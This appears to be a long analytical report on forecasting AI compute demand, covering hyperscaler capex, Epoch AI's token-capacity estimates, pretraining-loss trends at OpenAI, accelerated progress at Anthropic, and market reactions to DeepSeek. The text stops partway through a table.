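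Chip spending rose slightly faster than capex (84% compared with 73%), which would fit a 6% rise in the chips' share of capex. That share probably rose more at the hyperscalers, because the 84% covers all buyers and the hyperscalers were adding compute faster than the rest. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

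These factors account for the whole gap partly because the chips' share is calculated as whatever remains after the other two. The size of each factor's share is uncertain. Epoch AI's records list each chip at the same price in every quarter, so they don't reflect discounts or price rises. As Epoch AI notes, the prices also exclude servers, networking and buildings, which account for much of capex. Companies may also pay for equipment in a different quarter from the one in which the chips arrive.

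### How many tokens can the world's chips produce?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate each second. This is a direct estimate of how much work the chips can do for users, which dollars and H100-equivalents don't measure.

Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Together they had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them were in racks of 72, which makes about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks.

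Epoch AI based the calculation on Kimi K2.6, then the most capable model anyone could download, because outsiders don't know the designs of the leading closed models. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits each.

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results. How fast the chips can calculate limits the speed of this stage. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips have to read the parameters and the stored results from memory again, so memory speed is usually the limit. Epoch AI assumed that each stage takes as long as the calculations or the data movement, whichever is longer.

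Serving many users together saves time, because one reading of the parameters serves them all. Suppose a GB200 rack handles B requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Over both stages, the times in milliseconds are roughly:

calculating = 1.5 × B

moving data = 869 + 0.5 × B

The 869 comes almost entirely from reading 500 gigabytes a thousand times, once per output token, at 576 terabytes a second. The 0.5 × B is the time spent reading each user's stored results. Operators can overlap the stages by preparing the next group of requests while the current one waits for memory, so the total is close to the longer of the two times. Memory is the limit up to about 870 requests, so adding requests raises output until then. After that, calculation is the limit, and more requests only make each user wait longer. At that point the rack produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds,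 or about 670,000 a second. Epoch AI's more detailed version, which includes the common technique of drafting several tokens ahead with a small model, gives a little over 600,000.

Real systems are slower, and Epoch AI estimated the difference by comparing its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version with the same basic design. The runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It tests chips from different makers with current software, according to the firm's *About InferenceX*. The predictions fit the runs best when Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduced the estimated output of a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second.

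The 27,000 GB200 racks could therefore produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and the faster GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. That total assumes 8,000 tokens of input per request, and it falls sharply when requests are longer. With 25,000 tokens of input, typical of a coding agent, it is 6 billion. With 128,000, as in a long coding session, it is 500 million. Making the input 16 times as long thus cuts output by a factor of 40, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones and the amount of calculation grows faster than the length of the text.

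Errors in several of the assumptions could change the estimate considerably. Before the corrections, the predictions were on average five times too high, though less so for the fastest runs. The corrections may not apply to a full rack, because the test runs used far fewer chips. The leading closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6 (Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is), so the same chips would produce fewer tokens with them. Epoch AI also left out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power, which lowers the estimate, and assumed that none of the chips it counted were busy with research or training, which raises it.

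Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4 times a year for a fixed model and request length. The computing speed of the installed chips is growing at that rate, and their memory speed is growing 4.1 times a year.

### Is the demand for tokens larger than that?

Epoch AI compared its estimate with three indications of demand. One is Google's report that its products process 1.2 billion tokens a second. That figure very likely includes both input and output tokens. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, Google would be generating about 130 million tokens a second. Another is Exponential View's estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Even if all of those were output tokens, the chips Epoch AI counted could generate them if requests were short or medium-length.

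For the third, Epoch AI asked what would happen if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at two technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. If each used 1 million to 25 million output tokens a day, they would need 200 million to 4 billion a second. With the longest requests, the chips could produce 500 million a second.

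The upper end of that range does not measure actual use. The Apple figure is a spending limit, and nobody knows how many engineers reach it. The Meta figure covers all staff and assumes 25 input tokens for each output token. Neither company is typical, and most employers would hesitate to pay $300 a day per engineer. The survey was about a year old, so it probably understates how many developers use AI every day.

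Epoch AI gave more weight to growth. Google's token count and Exponential View's total had both risen about tenfold in a year, three times as fast as capacity, so it concluded that a computing shortage was likely, if it had not already begun.

The comparison between token growth and chip growth is weak evidence of a shortage, because Google and Exponential View counted tokens that providers already had enough chips to produce. If tokens grew tenfold while the installed stock of chips tripled, each token needed about a third as much computing, or providers moved chips to inference from other work or kept them busier. Much of the growth could have come from small models answering simple questions, such as the summaries in Google's search results. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models the tokens came from or how long the requests were, and that price changes affected use. Rising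 rents for chips and Anthropic's limits on use at busy times are better evidence of a shortage, because they show that customers wanted more than they could get.

Capacity for some kinds of work has also grown faster than the May estimate implied. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that capacity for agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute had grown only 2.6 times. It used a new index that, according to its *Our latest work*, rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. Agents work with long inputs, so they depend on memory more than ordinary chat does. New chips have improved more in memory and communication than in calculating speed, and a forecast in H100-equivalents doesn't include that improvement.

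Even so, the growth in agent capacity is less than half the growth in tokens. How many agents the chips can support depends mostly on which model the agents use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on a frontier model, or billions on efficient models that anyone can download. A forecast of how many agents people will use is therefore little help in estimating chip demand unless it also specifies the model.

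### Who uses the compute?

The five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so total demand need not follow their plans closely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million, for a total of 6.1 million. That is 38% of the chips then running if new chips take three months to go into operation, or 51% if they take six.

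The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies divide their chips between AI development and other businesses. Google DeepMind's 90% interval is 1.0 million to 2.5 million. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division, which rents some of it to other companies and uses some to run Google's own models for customers. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta was using about half of its chips to select the posts, videos and advertisements that users see, though Meta has since moved toward developing frontier models.

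Demand for chips to run these recommendation systems doesn't depend on frontier training runs. According to Epoch AI, Meta said that people were spending 5% more time on Facebook and 30% more on Instagram videos than a year before, and credited much of the increase to better AI recommendations. More time spent means more advertising revenue, so Meta has a reason to buy these chips whatever happens to the loss of the next language model. Smaller AI developers, downloadable models, image and video generation, biology and robotics probably use much of the rest. Some of the remaining chips run frontier models, because cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI thinks this could add as much as 5% of the world's compute to the developers' share.

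The five companies use only part of their compute to build new models. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest for serving customers. If the other four split theirs the same way, research and training at all five took between a fifth and a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

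OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing capacity did not rise until 2025, after the boom in chip sales had begun. During 2024, OpenAI's capacity grew 3.7-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000. Epoch AI's sales records show the world's stock growing about 4.3-fold that year, though the earlier records leave out some chip makers and so slightly exaggerate the growth. In 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold while the world's stock tripled. Its share of the computing capacity of all AI chips sold to date fell from about 6.4% to 5.6% in 2024, then rose to 8.3% in 2025.

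OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their computing faster than the industry as a whole because their revenue is growing faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute grew from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year by late 2026.

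Some of that spending pays for existing chips to pass from one user to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal greatly increased the compute available to Anthropic without adding to the world's total. A forecaster who extended Anthropic's fourfold growth to the whole industry would count such transfers as new demand. The transfers can't continue indefinitely, because the developers' share of the world's compute has a limit.

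### Higher prices in the capex figures

Dollar forecasts have become harder to convert into compute since memory prices began rising steeply in late 2025. In August 2026 TrendForce expected the largest cloud companies to raise capex by 50% in 2027, and by October it expected 60%. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026) attributed the change mainly to three factors, which EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* lists as more expensive complete server systems, higher component costs caused by shortages, and some suppliers' requests for payment in advance. None of these provides more chips in 2027, though advance payments may secure chips for later years. Those payments count as spending before any hardware arrives.

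TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise about another 270% in 2026, which would make the same memory about six times as expensive. Prices for server solid-state drives rose 35% and then a projected 235% over the same periods. High-bandwidth memory, which made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, could cost 70% to 140% more in 2027.

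TrendForce expects memory to take 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If total capex rises 50%, these shares mean that spending on memory more than doubles while spending on everything else falls by 9%. Spending on processors, buildings and power seems unlikely to fall in a year when TrendForce also expects shipments of AI servers to rise by almost 36%, so the 68% may be too high. Even at a much smaller share, memory would account for most of the increase in capex.

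In its October forecast, TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027. It expects shipments to rise only 36%, so revenue per server would rise about 41%. Part of that increase is inflation, and part reflects the greater computing power of newer systems, which unit counts don't measure. For example, the number of Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Epoch AI found that their total computing power doubled.

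Higher prices explain only part of the recent growth in spending. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the year to July 2026, and the company told regulators that higher unit sales contributed more than higher prices.

The usual conversion from dollars to compute still looks too optimistic for these years. If capex grows 60% and price-performance improves 30%, companies buy 2.1 times as much compute, but they buy only 1.6 times as much if rising component prices cancel the improvement. There are already signs that compute per dollar of capex is growing more slowly in 2026. TrendForce expects capex at nine cloud companies to rise 106% that year. If chip sales keep to their recent trend of 2.5-fold growth, each dollar of capex will correspond to about 21% more new compute than in 2025, well below the 56% gain in 2025. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 figure covers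 only five companies.

According to TrendForce, cloud companies could respond to expensive memory by spending even more or by ordering systems with less memory in each. The second choice would let them buy as many chips as planned, and the total in H100-equivalents would stay the same. But the chips would handle fewer long requests at once, so the computing available for agents would grow more slowly than the chip count.

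## Where have capability and the need for computing come apart?

Capability and the need for computing have each changed without a matching change in the other. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved enormously while their pretraining, the initial training on text, hardly improved. In 2026 progress sped up at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and faster growth in training compute apparently did not cause the speedup at Anthropic. A given level of ability also kept getting cheaper, and demand for AI agents jumped at a time that no scaling law could have predicted.

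### OpenAI's flat years

The loss record that Pachocki published in November 2026 is the best evidence on OpenAI's pretraining. It covers 13 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not post-training. OpenAI tested them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Perplexity is easier to picture than loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 is a perplexity of e^0.91, or about 2.5. On average, GPT-4 was as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely options.

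Almost three years later, GPT-5.2 was hardly any better. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be points on Epoch AI's index. If so, the best models without reasoning would have needed almost four years to gain those 22 points.

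Some of the gain also came from using more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and visible chains of reasoning within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. One index, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so part of the gain may depend on having outside tools and enough compute for many attempts.

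In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Extra compute improved a model more when used for post-training than for pretraining, and OpenAI could do the post-training sooner on a smaller model. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute again, because post-training had been able to grow very quickly only by starting from a small base. Once it used a large part of the budget, it could grow only about as fast as the budget did.

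Pretraining began to improve again in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3. This fits Epoch AI's prediction but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for any of these models.

A forecaster who estimated OpenAI's computing needs from the size of its latest pretraining run would have been far too low in 2025. Based on GPT-5, they would have concluded that the company needed less computing than before, but its capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled that year. They would probably have expected the wrong hardware too. Pretraining depends more on calculating speed, but during reinforcement learning a model writes long attempts one token at a time, and memory speed usually limits that work.

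### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, which is unreleased. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A scaling law would suggest a gradual slowdown instead. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller as the loss does.

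The 2020 formula also gives a rough idea of which of the two periods was unusual. Near a loss of 0.9, fivefold yearly growth in compute should lower the loss in one year by

0.9 × (1 − 5^(−0.05)) ≈ 0.07

If better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, the combined effect is like 15-fold annual growth, and the loss should fall by about 0.11 in a year. It has fallen about 40% faster than that since February but fell only a fifth as fast before then, so the slow years look at least as odd as the fast one. OpenAI also doesn't look especially fast over the whole period. By the same formula, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to the 0.76 of the model that began producing major mathematical results takes about 37 times the compute. That is a little over two years of fivefold annual growth, and OpenAI took more than three. These comparisons are rough because Kaplan and colleagues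 measured their exponent on ordinary text with 2020 methods, while OpenAI's test uses code.

They do favour an explanation from gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, who thinks OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it released the results of a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then apply everything it had learned in those two years, using computing capacity that had grown a lot since its last successful increase in scale. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened,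 only that any other explanation should have to be better than this one.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it can't show whether compute or better methods explain the break. Raschka would like to see the same models' loss plotted against training compute. If the models fell on one smooth curve, compute would explain the break. If newer models had a lower loss than older ones trained with the same compute, better methods would explain at least part of it.

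Part of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are individually harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the models from GPT-4o onward look worse than they were and exaggerate how flat the earlier years were. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artefact. The blog expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

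Capability indices did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason that METR published on 5 December, which is that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A base model could be much better at predicting the next token and still gain little from a long chain of reasoning. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

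This makes the sevenfold acceleration less dramatic for forecasting than it sounds. An estimate based on the pre-2026 trend would have been much too high for the compute OpenAI needed to reach a loss of 0.76, but if gw is right that OpenAI was making up for lost time, extending the new trend will probably give estimates that are too low.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused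 this acceleration. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers cannot check the conclusion about its causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

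If METR is right, the effect on compute forecasts is large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of two things:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier measures how much more each operation achieves with better methods. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of three, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If the pace of progress doubles, two years of growth happen in one, and effective compute grows 15 × 15, or 225-fold. If training compute still grows only fivefold, better methods have to supply a factor of 45. A forecaster who kept assuming a factor of three would overestimate the compute needed for the next year's models by a factor of 15. If the pace rises to only 1.4 times its previous rate, METR's lower estimate, the overestimate is about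 threefold. Both results assume that the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute. On Cotra's own assumptions, the multiplier has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, compared with 3.5 times in this example.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from AI agents doing research. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because they were not good enough at the time. If Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, its acceleration should be a one-time increase, and forecasters shouldn't take it as evidence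 that AI will keep speeding up its own development.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but argues that METR gave it too much of the credit. New methods come from testing ideas, which takes both researchers and compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the labour alone, for example with AI agents, speeds up progress 1.46-fold, while doubling research compute as well speeds it up twofold. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong incentive to give them more chips. When Tadepalli counts those chips, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

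METR's finding is about training compute, which is only part of a company's demand for compute. A company can need less compute for each model and still need more in total if it uses what it saves to look for better methods. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, which is consistent with this, although much of that money goes to serving customers.

Pretraining loss would not reflect all of this progress either. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

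### The falling cost of a given ability

Epoch AI's standard estimate of algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in compute needed for a given performance, is based on language models released up to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which means it fell to about a third of its previous level each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is five to 14 months. Across that interval, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 over one year and by a factor of 20 to about 4,100 over five years. A forecaster can therefore justify almost any long-range estimate of the compute needed for a given ability by choosing a halving time within the interval.

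The compute that a better method saves also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 75% in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that measured the method on small runs would underestimate what it saves on large ones. If training runs stopped growing, some of the apparent progress in methods would stop too, because it came from using existing methods at larger scales.

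Davidson thinks this bias is small in AI companies' own figures because the companies probably measure progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes relatively little in that time. The bias could be much larger in estimates covering a decade, during which training compute grew by many orders of magnitude.

Prices for using a model have fallen faster than training costs. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell a thousandfold over two years, or about 32-fold a year, which is within the same range.

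A 50-fold fall in price doesn't mean the work needs a fiftieth of the chips. At the rates Epoch AI has used, cheaper hardware lowers the price by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5 a year, and it doesn't reduce the number of operations. Smaller models and better serving software reduce the compute per answer, while lower profit margins reduce only the price. Companies rarely publish enough to separate these causes. The first model to reach a given score is also often expensive, which makes the later fall in price look steeper.

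Forecasters who multiply the expected number of tasks by today's compute per task will overestimate computing demand, because the same tasks will soon run on smaller models. They will underestimate it if they assume the whole fall in price comes from using less compute. The overestimate is partly offset because customers have tended to move to better models as soon as they could afford them.

### Coding agents and the revenue jump of 2026

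The estimates so far concern how much compute a given ability takes, but demand for an ability can also change suddenly, as it did in late 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point. They were only incrementally better than earlier models, but they had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which they could solve many much harder coding problems. Later in the year, Willison thought OpenAI and Anthropic had found a product that businesses badly wanted. There were also stories of companies surprised by how much their staff were spending on AI.

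You and Bye report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026, more than tripling in the first quarter of 2026. They think coding agents may have passed a critical threshold around the release of Opus 4.5.

Even a perfect forecast of the loss of OpenAI's models would have been wrong about when agents became popular. GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's, and the loss only began to fall quickly in February 2026, when agents were already popular.

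Measures of the agents' work come closer. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon used to double every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) and has doubled every three and a half months among more recent models (about tenfold a year). If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, a tenfold increase in compute came with a 5.5-fold increase in the horizon on the old trend and a 27-fold increase on the new one. But the horizon also grew fairly smoothly through late 2025, and a forecaster could have extended that curve correctly without knowing at what task length companies would start handing work to agents in bulk.

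A forecast of compute made in the autumn of 2025 from existing use would therefore have been too low. It is hard to say by how much, because revenue is an imprecise guide to the number of chips in use. OpenAI earned about $10 billion a year for each gigawatt from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, Anthropic's additional $56 billion would have needed about 5.6 gigawatts, three times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic is unlikely to have added that much in seven months. It probably earned more from each gigawatt, by charging for more valuable work, keeping its chips busier or moving them from research to serving customers. Its accounting also inflates its revenue relative to OpenAI's, because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

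Forecasts made just after such a jump can easily be too high. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022 and reached $1 billion on an annualised basis in 2023, after launching ChatGPT, but its growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. A similar slowdown may be happening in 2026. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter, a pace of 11-fold a year. It then took about four months to reach $105 billion, a pace of about sevenfold a year. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

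The industry's growth can also appear to accelerate when no single company's growth does. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If two companies start at the same size and one grows threefold a year and the other tenfold, their combined size grows 6.5-fold in the first year and 8.4-fold in the second. A forecaster who extended that increase would eventually predict more than tenfold growth, which the combined rate can never exceed while each company keeps growing at the same rate.

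### Are the savings spent on more computing?

People who expect demand to keep growing usually reply that efficiency doesn't reduce purchases, because developers and customers spend whatever they save on more computing. The evidence mostly supports this for developers. Since 2020, the compute needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by two-thirds each year, yet training compute has grown fivefold a year. Developers used the improvement to build better models instead of limiting their use of compute. OpenAI had learned to get more from a smaller model, but it still increased its computing capacity from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over the two years in which its pretraining loss barely changed.

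As a safety measure, Pachocki has suggested that AI companies agree not to push pretraining loss below a set limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Anthropic objected, in Lorica's summary, that such a limit would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Both take compute, so if Anthropic is right, even a binding limit on one use of chips would move much of the demand to other uses.

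The evidence that lower prices increase total compute use is weaker for customers. Most estimates of how they respond to lower prices are near or below the level at which total compute would rise. The growth in 2026 is also weak evidence, because it came from agents that could do something new, not from existing work getting cheaper. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes AI better. That loop can keep demand growing despite repeated efficiency gains, but only if each new generation of models is worth paying more for.

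The chip shortage may also make the reply look stronger than it is. While customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, a developer that halves its need for them doesn't reduce Nvidia's sales, because another customer buys the chips it no longer needs. Efficiency gains could start to reduce orders once supply catches up with demand, which Nvidia did not expect before early 2028.

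## How have investors reacted to news about scaling and efficiency?

Investors have sold AI shares heavily on news that AI might need fewer chips but have barely reacted to reports that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. Spending kept growing after each episode.

| Date | News | Price move | Capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2024 | Doubts about the return on AI spending | Nvidia −27% in seven weeks | Hyperscaler capex up 56% in 2024 |
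| November 2024 | Reports that larger training runs were gaining less | Nvidia −4% in a week | Guidance of $335 billion for 2025, up 35% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model | Nvidia −17% in a day | The same guidance; $416 billion spent in 2025 |
| February and March 2025 | Reports that Microsoft had dropped leases | Microsoft down about 1% in March, less in February | Microsoft's capex up 56% in 2025 |
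| August 2025 | GPT-5's release | Nvidia +2% in two days | 2026 consensus up from $465 billion to $527 billion, then $667 billion |
| March 2026 | Google's memory-saving algorithm | US chip index −4.8% in a day | 2026 consensus up from $667 billion in February to $794 billion in August |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Nvidia −4.6% in two days | TrendForce's forecast of 2027 growth up from 50% to 60% |

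### News of slower progress

In mid-2024, investors worried more about revenue than about scaling. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia estimated that AI would have to earn $600 billion a year to justify what companies were spending on it. Goldman Sachs published a report asking whether about $1 trillion of planned investment would ever pay off. Nvidia's shares fell 27% between 18 June and 7 August, but in those weeks American employment figures were also weak, investors who had borrowed in yen sold shares in a hurry, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reportedly delayed. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from doubts about AI. The hyperscalers did not cut back their spending.

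News reports in November 2024 provided a cleaner test of whether investors treated scaling laws as the basis of chip demand. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, as saying that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic. If investors had based their forecasts of chip demand on scaling laws, Nvidia's shares should have fallen sharply. They fell about 4% that week, mostly on a day when the Nasdaq index fell more than 2%.

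The reports of a slowdown were broadly right, since OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved between 2023 and late 2025 except in GPT-4.5. Investors who ignored them were also right about demand. They may have stayed calm partly because slower progress doesn't clearly raise or lower chip orders. A developer might buy fewer chips because each one brings less improvement, or more because matching a rival now takes more compute. OpenAI had also released its first reasoning models two months before the reports, which gave developers another use for chips. But a small price move is weak evidence of what investors believed, because they may already have heard rumours of a slowdown.

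GPT-5 disappointed many users when it was released in August 2025, but Nvidia's shares rose about 2% over that day and the next. They fell 3.5% on 19 August, after Altman said investors were overexcited about AI and a report from MIT researchers found that most companies' AI pilots had earned no measurable return. Again, doubts about revenue seem to have mattered more than doubts about progress. Investors did not yet have Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so we can't tell from this episode how they would have reacted to it.

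### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and test runs, compared with an outside estimate of about $79 million for GPT-4. Later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figures, but investors had little other information at the time.

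If a leading model cost so little, developers might need far fewer chips than they had planned to buy. On Monday 27 January Nvidia fell 17% and lost about $600 billion in value, which Fortune (2025) called the largest single-day drop ever. BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek shows how badly energy industry needs AI for growth* (2025) describes losses among uranium producers, gas pipeline operators and suppliers of cooling systems, and Good (2025) reported that power producers' shares had also tumbled. Investors seem to have expected less computing altogether, because they would have had no reason to sell shares in uranium producers if they had only expected Nvidia to lose business to a rival chip maker.

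Investors who sold electrical equipment shares after the DeepSeek news were probably thinking more about later years than about 2025. By 12 February the shares had fallen 15% on average, according to *Digesting DeepSeek news and what to do with electrical stocks here* (2025). Analysts at the broker Bernstein calculated that a fall of this size was equivalent to cutting five percentage points from the companies' annual earnings growth. But by then the hyperscalers had told investors to expect $335 billion of capex in 2025, well above the $289 billion implied by the consensus at the start of the year.

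The hyperscalers gave that guidance within about three weeks of R1's release. Companies of this size plan their budgets over months, so they must have settled most of the figure before they had heard of R1. The guidance does show that none of them thought the news serious enough to stop spending, but we can't tell from it what they would have spent if DeepSeek had never released the model.

### Which firms fell and which rose

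An event study measures a share's abnormal return, which is the difference between its actual return around a piece of news and the return predicted by its usual relationship to the market. Two event studies give the most detail on DeepSeek. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers American companies and separates the suppliers of AI from the firms that might use it. *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI* (Li, 2025) covers 152 companies listed in mainland China. Taboga reports price changes without adjusting for the market.

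| Study | Firms | Window in 2025 | Average return |
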